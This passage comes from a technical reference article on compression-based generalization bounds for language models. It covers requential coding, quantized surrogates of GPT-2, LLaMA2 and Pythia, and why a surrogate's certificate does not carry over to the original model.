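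The surrogates are still separate models, so their bounds do not certify an ordinarily trained GPT-2. The 7.65-bit bound shows only that a network with Monarch matrices in place of its linear layers, trained for five days on four GPUs, predicts text tolerably well. Lotfi and colleagues wrote of the earlier bounds, whose models generate poor text, that it is "unclear what these bounds can tell us about more performant language models". The Monarch model predicts text better, which reduces this difficulty, but the bound does not relate its weights or outputs to those of the ordinary model. The fluent sample text in the same paper comes from a rounded copy of the released GPT-2, not from any of these surrogates.

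### Requential coding

The methods above shorten the code by limiting what training can change. *Requential Coding* (July 2026) lets training change all the weights and instead shortens the code by describing how training produced them.

An older method, prequential coding, transmits a trained model by compressing its training data. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's probabilities, which takes as many bits as the model's log loss on that batch. Both sides then train on the batch, keeping their copies identical, and repeat this for each batch until the receiver has the trained model. But the code must specify every word of the training text, including the many details that no model could have predicted and that hardly affect the final weights.

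Requential coding drops the requirement that the model train on any particular text. It uses two networks of the same architecture, called the student and the teacher, which start from the same random weights. In the basic version, each step goes as follows:

1. The teacher trains on real text in the ordinary way.
2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from its own probabilities, using a random seed that the receiver also knows.
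3. The sender chooses one candidate by a rule that gives the chosen batch the same distribution as text written by the teacher, and records its number.
4. The student trains on the chosen batch.

The receiver needs only the starting weights, the seed, the training rule and the recorded numbers to reproduce the student exactly. It regenerates each chosen batch and trains on it, without using the teacher or any real text.

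Suppose, for example, that the student writes "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, while the teacher writes "cat" three quarters of the time. The sender goes through the student's candidates in order, accepting every "cat" and accepting each "dog" with probability one third. Among the accepted words, "cat" then appears three quarters of the time, matching the teacher. Encoding a word directly using the student's probabilities would take 1 bit. The accepted candidate's position in the list carries much less information, because the student and the teacher nearly agree.

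The exact measure of their disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the student assigns a text *x* the probability *P(x)* and the teacher assigns it *Q(x)*, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right]$$

In other words, it is the average number of extra bits the student needs to encode text written by the teacher. In the example, it is 0.19 bits per word. With a more efficient selection rule than the one described, the expected length of the whole code is at most

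$$\sum_t \left[\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t) + 2\log_2\left(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)\right) + 5.21\right]$$

where *t* runs over the training steps. A batch of 10,000 such words would take about 1,890 bits, plus 27 for the other two terms, instead of 10,000 bits. For the large batches used in training language models, the other terms are negligible, so the code length is roughly the divergence accumulated over the whole run. It does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

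Nobody could write this code out for a realistic batch size, because the sender would need to examine around 2 to the power of the divergence candidates at every step. With half a million tokens per batch and 0.05 bits of divergence per token, the number of candidates has almost 8,000 digits. *Requential Coding* draws each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution, and adds up the measured divergences. The certificate therefore relies on a proof that a code of about this length exists, while SubLoRA produces a file whose size anyone can check. The procedure takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. The actual code length can differ from the reported one because the batches are random. For a model with 100 million parameters, the estimated difference was below 1% with a probability of at least 99%, which is probably too small to matter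 for the bounds.

### The student's bound

The paper reports a code of about 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that roughly minimizes the loss for a given amount of computation. The best earlier bounds used 4 bits per parameter. The paper takes its bound from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. Two parts of the bound's penalty depend only on the code length and the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, they add up to 0.92 bits per token at 1 bit per parameter and 2.92 at 4 bits per parameter. A third part depends on how much the loss varies.

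The models trained on FineWeb, a large corpus of web text, had between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. Their requential bounds were lower than those for an ordinarily trained model whose weights were assumed to round to 4 bits without any loss of accuracy. This assumption favors the ordinarily trained model, because real rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. The requential bounds also improved as the models grew. The code length per parameter fell along a power law fitted to the five largest models. If this trend continued beyond the 1 billion parameters tested, the gap between the certified loss and the training loss would eventually vanish.

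For models trained on 2 billion characters of OpenWebText, with each of 96 possible characters as a token, the certified loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as model size grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.56. When the models were instead trained on 20 characters per parameter, the bound for the largest model was 0.26 nats above its training loss. The formula implies that a gap this small requires a code of at most about half a bit per parameter.

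All these bounds hold for the student, with smoothed predictions, and not for the teacher, which is the model that trained on real text. *Requential Coding* acknowledges in its discussion that the method gives a lossless code for "the student, not the teacher". The empirical risk in the bound is the student's loss on real text, although the student trained only on text it had generated itself.

The student is far closer to its teacher than the SubLoRA surrogate is to the ordinary GPT-2. At 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the divergence averages about 0.05 bits per token over the run. On text written by the teacher, the divergence equals the student's expected loss minus the teacher's, by definition. On real text, this is not guaranteed, but in the FineWeb experiments the gap between the two losses was also approximately equal to the divergence. So the student probably predicts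 real text almost as well as its teacher does on average. (What a small average divergence implies about particular behaviors is a separate matter.)

In the experiments with the best bounds, however, the teacher is not an ordinarily trained model. At intervals, the experimenters paused the student, reset the teacher to the student's weights, and trained the teacher on real text until it recovered its previous loss. Many networks have the same loss, and this procedure finds one close to the student, which shortens the rest of the code. The ordinarily trained model, whose test losses appear beside the bounds, is a third network, so even a proof that the student and teacher make nearly identical predictions would not apply to it without a further comparison.

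One could instead distill a finished model into a student, as *Requential Coding* proposes for models that did not come from distillation. According to the paper, such a student is not fundamentally different from a quantized copy, since both are lossy versions of an original and the divergence measures how much each has lost. This seems right, but it means measuring the divergence for the model in question. The small divergences in the experiments are between a student and a teacher that trained alongside it, and a finished model might be harder for a student to match.

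### Evidence about the ordinary model

The work on language models, like the earlier work on image classifiers, is meant to explain why large networks generalize. Lotfi and colleagues ask whether language models merely memorize their training text, and describe their bounds as mathematical proof that such models can generalize beyond it.

This is correct as a claim about what the architecture can do. The GPT-2 architecture has at least one setting of its weights that can be described by a short code and provably predicts new documents better than chance, and a training procedure can find such a setting from data. Classical theory could not establish this, because its bounds are vacuous for networks flexible enough to fit random labels.

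A certificate for one weight setting does not show that ordinary training will find a setting that also generalizes. Lotfi and colleagues point out that, among the weight settings of a flexible network that fit the training data, some classify test data correctly and others do not. The ordinary GPT-2's validation loss of 4.35 bits is good evidence that it generalizes on average, but that evidence comes from held-out text and does not depend on the surrogate.

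The two models should also differ greatly in how much they memorize. The SubLoRA surrogate's description is at most 100 kilobytes, so the surrogate cannot have stored more than a tiny part of a corpus of nine billion tokens, however it was trained. The ordinary network has over two thousand times as much storage space. Lotfi and colleagues note at the start of their paper that large language models can reproduce training examples word for word.

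Their conclusion about size has a similar problem. They applied SubLoRA to larger versions of GPT-2, with 354 to 849 million parameters, and obtained bounds on log loss between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, slightly better than the 12.12 for the smallest model. They take this to disprove the claim that larger models are simply better at regurgitating their training data. But each of the larger surrogates had at most 50,000 adjustable values, so a larger surrogate had hardly any more room for memorized text than a small one. The result suggests that, surprisingly, a larger random network contains better predictors for the same number of bits. It provides little evidence about how an ordinarily trained network uses its extra capacity. The improvement is also small, and the bounds on top-1 and top-100 error do not improve consistently with size, though Lotfi and colleagues tuned the larger models less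 thoroughly and expect that better bounds are possible.

Requential coding provides better evidence on both points, because the student can change all its weights and stays close to a model trained on real text. Larger students needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. When the training data were 100 million tokens repeated many times, the penalty rose faster than the training loss fell, and the best bound came after about one pass through the data. A code based only on the final weights, at a fixed number of bits each, would not have shown this, because its length stays the same however often the data repeat. These patterns plausibly hold for ordinary models too, since they share the student's architecture and reach similar losses.

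However, larger students may compress better partly because decoding them takes more computation. *Requential Coding* suggests that using a larger model to encode a small model's training data might shorten the small model's code too. The measured lengths are only upper limits on each model's shortest possible code, so they show that large students are simple for their size but not that small students are less so.

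## Certified models made by quantizing the original

Post-training quantization rounds a finished model's weights to a few bits each. Because the surrogate is made from the target, it keeps most of what the target learned. Lotfi and colleagues used this method to compute token-level bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The worked figures below were calculated for this reference unless a source is named.

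### Rounding the weights

A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, a 4-bit weight has 16 and a 2-bit weight has 4. The simplest method moves each weight to the nearest allowed value. GPTQ, QuIP and QuIP#, the methods behind most of the bounds below, instead try to preserve the output of each layer. They run some text through the model, called the calibration set, and record the inputs *x* that reach the layer. For a weight matrix *W*, QuIP looks for a rounded matrix *Ŵ* that makes this error small:

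$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(\hat{W}-W)x\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left((\hat{W}-W)\,H\,(\hat{W}-W)^{\top}\right)$$

The matrix *H* records how large the inputs are and how they vary together.

Suppose a layer has two inputs that are always equal, each with a weight of 0.4, and the weights must be rounded to whole numbers. Rounding each to the nearest whole number makes both 0, so the output falls from 0.8 times the input to 0. A better method rounds the first weight to 0 and adds its error of 0.4 to the second weight, which becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The output then equals the input, which reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.2 times the input. GPTQ and QuIP pass rounding errors along in this way through a whole weight matrix.

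A few very large weights would force the allowed values far apart, so QuIP first multiplies the weight matrix by random orthogonal matrices, which spreads large values over many entries. QuIP# does this with a randomized Hadamard transform and rounds weights in groups, choosing each group's values from a shared codebook.

A decoder can rebuild the rounded network from the rounded values, their scaling factors and the random seed, without *H* or the calibration text. Neither of these adds to the code length, and both can depend on the sample because the bound covers every model that the code can describe. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the LLaMA checkpoints with gzip and used the file sizes as code lengths.

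None of this proves that the rounded network predicts new text about as well as the original. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) bounds the layer-by-layer calibration error of GPTQ (also called OPTQ) and a related method. It describes guarantees for perplexity, which is log loss on another scale, as an open problem. It also largely leaves to future work the question of when a small error on calibration data implies a small error on other data.

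Rounding also affects some of a model's knowledge more than the rest. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 984 number sequences generated by short arithmetic programs, and separately on random sequences of the same integers. As the rounding got coarser, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the structured ones. Memorized text is harder to compress than general patterns, so a heavily rounded surrogate has probably memorized less than its target.

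### Bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2

Lotfi and colleagues used an older rounding method, from their work on image classifiers, on the released GPT-2 models. OpenAI trained these models on the WebText corpus, and the bounds use OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. The smallest model has a bound of 7.61 bits per token on log loss and 74.82% on top-1 error. These bounds are slightly better than those for the best separately trained surrogate, and they required no change to pretraining. The bounds rise to 8.50 bits and 79.19% for the 355-million-parameter model, and to 10.47 bits and 89.50% for the 774-million-parameter model.

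A comparison with Markov chains suggests that the 7.61-bit bound reflects real use of context. Lotfi and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small with context limited to the last few tokens, then quantized them. With one token of context, the transformer's bound was 11.1 bits and the Markov chain's was 10.5. With two tokens, the transformer's bound fell to 9.0 bits. The chain's rose to 15.3 because a chain has to store separate counts for every pair of tokens in its training data.

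For LLaMA2, they took public checkpoints that others had already rounded with QuIP# and evaluated them on Amber, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, scientific papers and other material. The full results give these bounds on log loss in bits per token and on top-1 error:

| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28; 47.55% | 4.35; 47.15% | 4.49; 47.64% |
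| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52; 47.85% | 4.76; 48.45% | 4.96; 49.46% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14; 56.24% | 6.77; 59.35% | 7.33; 62.53% |
| Uniform random guessing | 14.97; 99.99% | 14.97; 99.99% | 14.97; 99.99% |

The summary in the paper's main text has almost the same 2-bit figures for the two smaller models (4.28 bits and 47.50%, 4.51 bits and 47.85%). For the 70B model, it lists 6.39 bits and 58.26%. The full results list those figures, apart from rounding, for the chat version of that model, so the summary appears to contain the wrong row.

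The bounds get worse with size although the models get better, so a lower bound does not identify the better model. The bound on top-1 error is the sum of the error rate on sampled tokens, a penalty for the code length, and 1.2 percentage points because Lotfi and colleagues measured the error rate on only 10,000 tokens. If the code length is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, the penalty at 2 bits is 6.4 points for the 7B model and 20.1 for the 70B model. Subtracting the penalty and the 1.2 points from each bound leaves error rates of about 40% for the 7B model and 35% for the 70B model, yet the 70B model's bound is almost nine points higher. The same happens with models that Lotfi and colleagues trained on antibody sequences, where the bound is 1.62 bits for the smallest model, with 94 million parameters, and 2.41 bits for the largest, with 377 million.

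### Whether the certified models are deployed

Lotfi and colleagues claim "the first non-vacuous bounds for models that are deployed in practice", but in the appendix they write, more cautiously, that such models "can be deployed in practice".

Anyone can download and run the 2-bit LLaMA2 checkpoints. If a service ran one of them and always picked the most probable token, the top-1 certificate would cover its predictions exactly, since that certificate needs no smoothing. It would still be a token-level bound, so it would cover next tokens redrawn in contexts from Amber, not users' conversations.

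The stronger version needs evidence that people use these files, and the paper offers none. A reader who sees a bound "for LLaMA2-70B" will probably think of the model that Meta released, not a copy with four possible values per weight. The paper encourages this reading by describing the results as bounds "for the original model without aggressive subspace training". The procedure leaves the original's training unchanged, but the code length and measured error rate are those of the rounded copy.

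The paper supports its claim about text quality with a sample from the rounded GPT-2 small, a fluent paragraph about omega-3 fatty acids and inflammation. The sample shows that a model with a non-vacuous bound can write grammatical English, which the SubLoRA surrogate could not do, but it is little evidence of how well a LLaMA2 model writes at 2 bits.

### A bound that contains both models

The main theorem of *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* mentions the original model explicitly, which makes it easier to misread. Let *h* be the original, *q* its quantized copy and *sq* the copy with smoothed predictions. With natural logarithms, the theorem states that

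$$R_{sq} \le \hat{R}_h + \mathcal{C}\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} + (\hat{R}_q - \hat{R}_h)$$

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2 + \frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{|K|}{\delta}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *b* the bits per parameter and *V* the vocabulary size. *K* is a list of candidate values for a constant in the proof, and its contribution is negligible.

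The left side is the token-level population risk of the smoothed, quantized copy. On the right, *R̂*<sub>h</sub> is the original's training loss, $\mathcal{C}\ln V$ is the complexity per token times the loss of uniform guessing, and √(2$\mathcal{C}$) is the amount added for smoothing.

Σ measures how far the loss at each position is from its expected value if the next token were drawn from the model's own predictions. This term lets the theorem use an inequality whose main term is proportional to the complexity, instead of Azuma's inequality, whose penalty grows with the square root of the complexity. For $\mathcal{C}$ = 1/9 and a vocabulary of 50,000, Azuma's inequality would give a total penalty of about 3.2 nats, including the penalty from smoothing, and the new inequality gives about 1.7.

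The last term is the quantization gap, or how much rounding raises the loss on the training data. It contains −*R̂*<sub>h</sub>, which cancels the first term, so the right side is the quantized copy's training loss plus penalties and no longer depends on the original's loss. Suppose the original had memorized its training text and had a training loss of 0.1 nats, while the copy's loss was 2.1. The gap would be 2.0, and the bound would be the same as for an original with a loss of 2.0 and a gap of 0.1. In both cases, the theorem does not bound the original's loss on new text.

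The paper correctly labels the left side of the bound as the risk of "the smoothed and quantized version". But it writes the result as a limit on *R*<sub>sq</sub> − *R̂*<sub>h</sub>, plots the bound beside the original's training loss, and lists the quantization gap as a component of the generalization gap. Someone who skims it could easily conclude that the theorem limits how far the original's population risk exceeds its training loss, *R*<sub>h</sub> − *R̂*<sub>h</sub>, but *R*<sub>h</sub> does not appear in the theorem. *Requential Coding* avoids this problem by restating the bound with the same model on both sides, apart from smoothing.

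Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, distinguish the change in risk on the population from the change in risk on the sample. The phrase "quantization gap" can mean either, but only the change on the sample appears in the theorem.

### The illustration and the Pythia results

In the paper's illustration, where $\mathcal{C}$ is about 1/9, the four terms after the training loss are:

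| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity, $\mathcal{C}\ln V$ | 1.22 |
| Loss variation, Σ√$\mathcal{C}$ with Σ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Smoothing, √(2$\mathcal{C}$) | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | 0.10 |

They add up to about 1.8 nats. Adding this to a training loss of about 2 gives a certified loss of 3.8 nats, compared with nearly 11 for uniform guessing. The original's training loss is equivalent to guessing among 7 equally likely tokens, and the copy's certified loss is equivalent to guessing among 45.

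The measurements use Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose checkpoints and training data (the Pile) are public. The experimenters picked checkpoints with about 20 tokens per parameter and rounded them to 4 bits with GPTQ. Larger models had lower training loss and better bounds. The quantization gap and the loss variation each contributed a fraction of a nat and shrank with size. Most of the penalty came from the complexity and smoothing terms, which total about 2.0 nats at every model size for 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter.

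The fitted curve for Σ is 0.27 + 8337*N*<sup>−0.54</sup>, or about 0.39 for a billion parameters. The value of 0.1 in the illustration is therefore too optimistic for any of these models, but the difference is only about 0.1 nats.

GPTQ failed to round the 12-billion-parameter model properly, so the experimenters left it out. They suspected that the drop in learning rate at the end of training caused the failure, since this was the only checkpoint from that stage. The original may well have predicted text better than all the smaller models, but without a good rounded copy it had no useful bound. For the two smallest models, no saved checkpoint had the right number of tokens per parameter, so the experimenters interpolated every quantity between checkpoints. The resulting points help show the trend but do not certify any actual network.

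The paper also argues that larger models should be easier to round. A second-order expansion of the loss around the trained weights gives a limit on the increase in training loss,

$$L(\hat{w}) - L(w) \le \frac{2\ln(2N^2/\delta)\,2^{-2b-2}}{N}\,\left(\mathrm{Tr}\,H^{1/2}\right)^2$$

where *H* is now the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and not QuIP's matrix of inputs. Each extra bit per weight divides this limit by four. If the trace grows more slowly than the square root of *N*, larger models need fewer bits per weight for the same loss. The paper estimates the trace for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and finds that the second derivatives are concentrated in few directions, which supports the argument. However, the argument assumes that no second derivative is negative, which is not always true of the measured ones, and it relies on a version of QuIP that is too slow to run.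 It also concerns training loss, so it could explain a small quantization gap without extending the certificate to the original.

### Certifying the original weights

A 16-bit checkpoint is already a finite string of bits. Lamb and colleagues note that their certificate applies to any model that a decoder can rebuild from an explicit code. The bounds here also apply to any such model. For top-1 error, the model doesn't need smoothing either, so putting the original model's code length into the formula gives a bound for that model itself.

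The penalty on top-1 error depends only on the bits per weight *b* and the number of sample tokens per parameter *r*. Ignoring tiny terms, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2}{2r}}$$

Lossless compression can also reduce the 16 bits per weight. Many models store weights in BF16, a format with 8 exponent bits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that these 8 bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information, because a few exponents are far more common than the rest. *ZipServ* (2026) reports a similar figure for Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen models and derives an average of about 10.6 bits per weight. *From a Lossless (~1.5:1) Compression Algorithm for Llama2 7B Weights* (2024) reports about the same compression for LLaMA2-7B. The decoder recovers every weight exactly, so the certified model is still the original.

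| Model and sample | 2 bits | 4 bits | 10.6 bits (lossless) | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 20.1 | 28.4 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| 7B parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 6.4 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
| 8B parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

The entries are penalties in percentage points. The third row uses round numbers to illustrate a model trained on far more data than is compute-optimal.

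A bound for the original LLaMA2-7B also requires its error rate on Amber. The published bounds imply error rates of about 40.0%, 38.1% and 37.4% at 2, 3 and 4 bits, assuming that each compressed file's size is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. Lotfi and colleagues plot the actual sizes but do not tabulate them. The rates fall and level off as precision rises, as expected if the assumption is roughly right, and a 10% error in the sizes would change the rates by less than half a percentage point. If the original's error rate is between 37.4% and 40%, its bound is between 57% and 59% at 16 bits, or between 53% and 56% with lossless compression.

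This certificate is 6 to 12 points weaker than the one for the 2-bit copy, but it covers the target model directly and requires no assumption about how similar the two models are. It is the better choice for a reader who wants a guarantee about the released LLaMA2-7B.

For the 70B model, the same calculation gives an error bound of 91% to 93% at 16 bits, or 80% to 82% with lossless compression. Starting from the 58.26% in the main text would give 95%, but that figure seems to belong to the chat model. A bound of 93% certifies that the model's first choice is right at least 7% of the time, which is non-vacuous but hardly useful. Quantization matters much more for this model because the sample has only 17 tokens per parameter.

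Results are similar for log loss, though the certificate then covers the original weights with smoothed predictions. If the original's loss is no higher than the 4-bit copy's and α is between 0.01 and 0.1, the 16-bit bound is about 6.1 to 6.4 bits for the 7B model and 12.5 to 13.5 bits for the 70B model, compared with 14.97 bits for uniform guessing. The sharper theorem gives a non-vacuous bound even at 20 tokens per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a training loss of 2 nats and Σ = 0.3, the 16-bit bound is about 9.3 nats, below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. But α is then about 0.36, so more than a third of each certified prediction comes from the uniform distribution.

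Quantization is nearly unnecessary for the model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4 would lower the penalty on top-1 error by 2.7 points, and any extra mistakes would offset part of that. If the original model's error rate were 40%, its full-precision bound would be about 47%, slightly below what Lotfi and colleagues certified for LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits. Under the sharper theorem, the full-precision penalty on log loss is about 0.2 nats, with an α of 0.006. Rounding to 4 bits would reduce it by about 0.11 nats, roughly the size of the quantization gap in the paper's illustration. The experimenter would have to measure the training loss on many more than 10,000 tokens, because a sample of 10,000 would add another 0.2 nats.

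In published results, the benefit of coarser rounding disappears as data increase. For LLaMA2-7B, the bound on top-1 error is lower at 3 bits than at 2. Lamb and colleagues found the same pattern in certifying models that classify text as safe or unsafe. On two benchmarks with about 800 and 1,300 examples, 2 bits gave the best average certificates for their most compact adaptation method. On two others with about 29,000 and 300,000 examples, 4 bits did better because the shorter code at 2 bits no longer made up for the added errors.

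Neither *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* nor Lotfi and colleagues report this calculation for LLaMA2 or Pythia at full precision, and the quantization-based bounds in *Requential Coding* all use 4-bit codes. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* also derives a version of its bound without quantization. It estimates a model's information content as the length of its prequential code minus the bits needed to encode the training text with the finished model. For Pythia, the estimate grows as 600,000 times the square root of the number of parameters. At 7 billion parameters, this is about 7 bits per parameter, well below what lossless storage requires. However, as *Requential Coding* points out, no decoder can rebuild the model from the difference between two code lengths, so the estimate is a heuristic, not a certificate. A decoder can rebuild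 the model from the full prequential code, but that code is so long that the bound is vacuous.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal come closest to a published bound for unquantized weights. Using a different measure of complexity and 200,000 calibration tokens, they report bounds of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B. Uniform guessing gives 15.62 and 17.97 bits, respectively. With 32,000 tokens, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than uniform guessing.

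### Conditions on the code and the data

All these figures require a code that does not depend on the sample. Otherwise, one could assign LLaMA2-7B the one-bit code "0" and incur almost no penalty. The decoder would then have to contain the model's trained weights, and the proof fails if the training data included the sample. A fixed-length code avoids this problem. It can use the model's architecture and number format if these were chosen without looking at the sample, or if the code includes the bits needed to record the choice. At 16 bits per parameter, an auditor could calculate the code length from the parameter count without the weights file.

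As with the fine-tuned GPT-2, the code can leave out a base model that does not depend on the sample. Lamb and colleagues use this to fine-tune existing safety classifiers. They keep the base model at full precision and encode only the change, which can take as few as 80 bits for an 8-billion-parameter model. This certifies the exact classifier that someone would deploy, but only if the base model was not trained on the certification examples. BeaverTails, their largest benchmark, has been public since 2023, so checking this requires knowing what data the base models were trained on.

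The sample must also be large and come from the source the guarantee is meant to describe, but it need not be the model's training data. Lotfi and colleagues did not know what Meta had trained LLaMA2 on, and their bound is still valid because it covers every model the code can describe. The penalty depends on the number of tokens in the sample, however many the developer used for training. For the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, the penalty would be 19 points for an outside auditor with only the 1.2 trillion tokens of Amber and 5.4 for the developer with all 15 trillion. The auditor's certificate would also describe next tokens in Amber's contexts, which may differ greatly from the text in the developer's corpus.

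## Why training data alone do not link the two models

Let *f* be the target and *h* the surrogate. Then

$$R(f) = R(h) + [R(f) - R(h)]$$

A compression bound limits the first term on the right. The second is a difference between two population risks, which nobody can compute from the training sample. The obvious substitute is the difference between the two empirical risks, and this substitution introduces an error of

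$$[R(f)-R(h)] - [\hat R(f)-\hat R(h)] = [R(f)-\hat R(f)] - [R(h)-\hat R(h)]$$

The first bracket on the right is the amount by which the target's population risk exceeds its training loss. The certificate was supposed to limit this same quantity, so the argument is circular. Because *f* was trained to do well on this sample, a limit on the bracket has to cover every network that training could have produced, and the penalty then depends on the target's own code length. Accepting that penalty gives a certificate for the target directly, which makes the surrogate unnecessary. The quantization gap in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* is a training-data difference of this kind.

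Calculations below that name no source are this reference's own.

### A target that memorized its sample

Arora and colleagues trained the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly shuffling the labels. The network learned 100% of the training labels but got only 9.86% of the validation images right, no better than guessing.

A certified surrogate whose code is too short to memorize 50,000 random labels would have an error of about 90% on both the training images and new ones. The target's error on the training images is 90 points lower. Subtracting this difference from the surrogate's certified error would give an estimate near zero for the target's error on new images, but its actual error there was 90.14%.

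Counting the inputs on which the two models disagree is safer than subtracting their error rates. In this example, they would disagree on about 90% of the training images, which is a clear warning. But two models can also agree on every training image and almost nowhere else. For example, a target could store a 64-bit fingerprint of each training image, output the surrogate's answer when an image matches a fingerprint, and output some other class otherwise. The fingerprints take up 400 kilobytes, while ten million 32-bit weights take up 40 megabytes, so a large network has room for them. Ordinary training surely doesn't produce such a network, but this is an assumption about training, and agreement on the training images is no evidence for it.

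### Token-level bounds are an exception

A token-level bound covers only contexts already in the sample, so anyone with the two models can look up their first choices in all of them. Where the choices are the same, both models are equally likely to be wrong about the redrawn token. Where they differ, the chances of error differ by at most 1. For top-1 error, it follows that

$$R_{\text{tok}}(f) \le R_{\text{tok}}(h) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\,f \text{ and } h \text{ have different first choices after } x_{<i}\,\right]$$

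The last term requires no new data and no penalty for the target's complexity. The inequality still holds under the fingerprint trick, because a target that agrees with the surrogate in every sampled context has the same token-level error.

For LLaMA2-7B, the 4-bit copy has a certified error of 47.64%, and lossless coding of the original gives a bound between 53% and 56%. Certifying the original through the 4-bit copy would therefore give a lower bound if the two models' first choices differ in fewer than about 5% of contexts. The method is much weaker for log loss, where the difference between the models depends on the unknown probability of every possible next token, so one has to assume the worst token in each context.

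The link requires no extra work only because the guarantee is limited to the sampled contexts. The circularity remains for new documents or new inputs to a classifier.

### Stability measured on the training sample

The compression theorem of Arora and colleagues has the form

$$R(h) \le \hat R_\gamma(f) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{m}}\right)$$

Here the surrogate has *q* parameters, each with *r* possible values, and its outputs differ from the target's by at most γ on every training input. *R̂*<sub>γ</sub>(*f*) is the share of the *m* training examples on which the target's score for the correct class does not exceed its highest other score by more than γ. The population risk on the left is the surrogate's, and the target appears only through its training performance.

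"Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach" uses the target's noise stability, measured on the training inputs, to find a small surrogate. The paper suggests that the guarantee could be extended to the target by showing that a network that is noise-stable on the training data is also noise-stable on all inputs, but leaves this to future work. That step would itself be a generalization claim about the target. An AlexNet trained on shuffled labels was measurably less stable than one trained on correct labels, which is some evidence for the claim, but a correlation between two networks is far from a proof.

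A link that holds at every input can be established without data, by bounding how much each layer could amplify a change and multiplying these limits together. The resulting bound is very loose, because real networks amplify errors far less than the worst case allows. For VGG-19, another image classifier, the best earlier bound based on such products was about 10<sup>15</sup>, far worse than a bound that only counts parameters.

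The noise-stability bound is better, but it doesn't yield a usable number even for the surrogate. Arora and colleagues left out the constants, the logarithms and the dependence on depth when they computed it. Even so, their formula gives about 3.5 million effective parameters for a layer that has 589,824.

### Limiting what training could have produced

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, start from the same decomposition as above and identify the population distance between the two networks as the main difficulty. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a set can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the data points. A set of functions that can memorize anything has a high complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, their bound is

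$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{G}) + C\,\mathrm{Rad}_{r}(\mathcal{F}-\mathcal{G})$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ contains the possible surrogates and $\mathcal{F}$ the networks that training could have produced. The last term concerns differences in loss between a network in $\mathcal{F}$ and one in $\mathcal{G}$, and includes only pairs whose outputs are within a distance *r* of each other on the population. Differences between such similar networks vary little from one input to the next, so a sample measures them more accurately than it measures either network's loss.

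The target's complexity comes back in the choice of *r*. To infer that two networks are close on the population from the fact that they are close on the sample, Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every pair satisfies

$$\|f-h\|^2_{\text{population}} \le 2\left(\|f-h\|^2_{\text{sample}} + r_*^2\right)$$

and *r*<sub>\*</sub> grows with the complexity of the set of differences. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every network of the given architecture, the bound depends on the number of parameters, which they call unavoidable.

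The improvement comes from making $\mathcal{F}$ smaller. Suzuki and colleagues assume that the weight matrices are nearly low-rank, meaning that the $j$-th largest singular value of each matrix falls off faster than $1/\sqrt{j}$. The main term then depends on the number of nodes instead of the number of parameters. For layers 1,000 nodes wide, this divides the quantity under the square root by about 1,000. Checking the assumption on a trained network requires no data, since the singular values depend only on the weights.

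The theorem also requires bounded inputs and outputs and a loss that changes no faster than the output does. Its bound applies to the original network and, under these assumptions, can shrink faster with sample size than earlier bounds for the compressed one. But nobody has worked out the value of the universal constant *C*, which Bazinet and colleagues give as the reason the bound can't be computed.

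### Generating new inputs

A target that behaves differently outside its sample is easy to expose if one can test it there. Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, generate the additional inputs artificially. They first show that the target's error is at most twice the average distance between the two models' output probabilities, plus twice the average probability that the surrogate assigns to wrong answers. The second quantity involves only the surrogate, so its low complexity is enough to limit it. The first involves the target but no labels, so any suitable source of inputs will do. Leaving out the penalties, the inequality is

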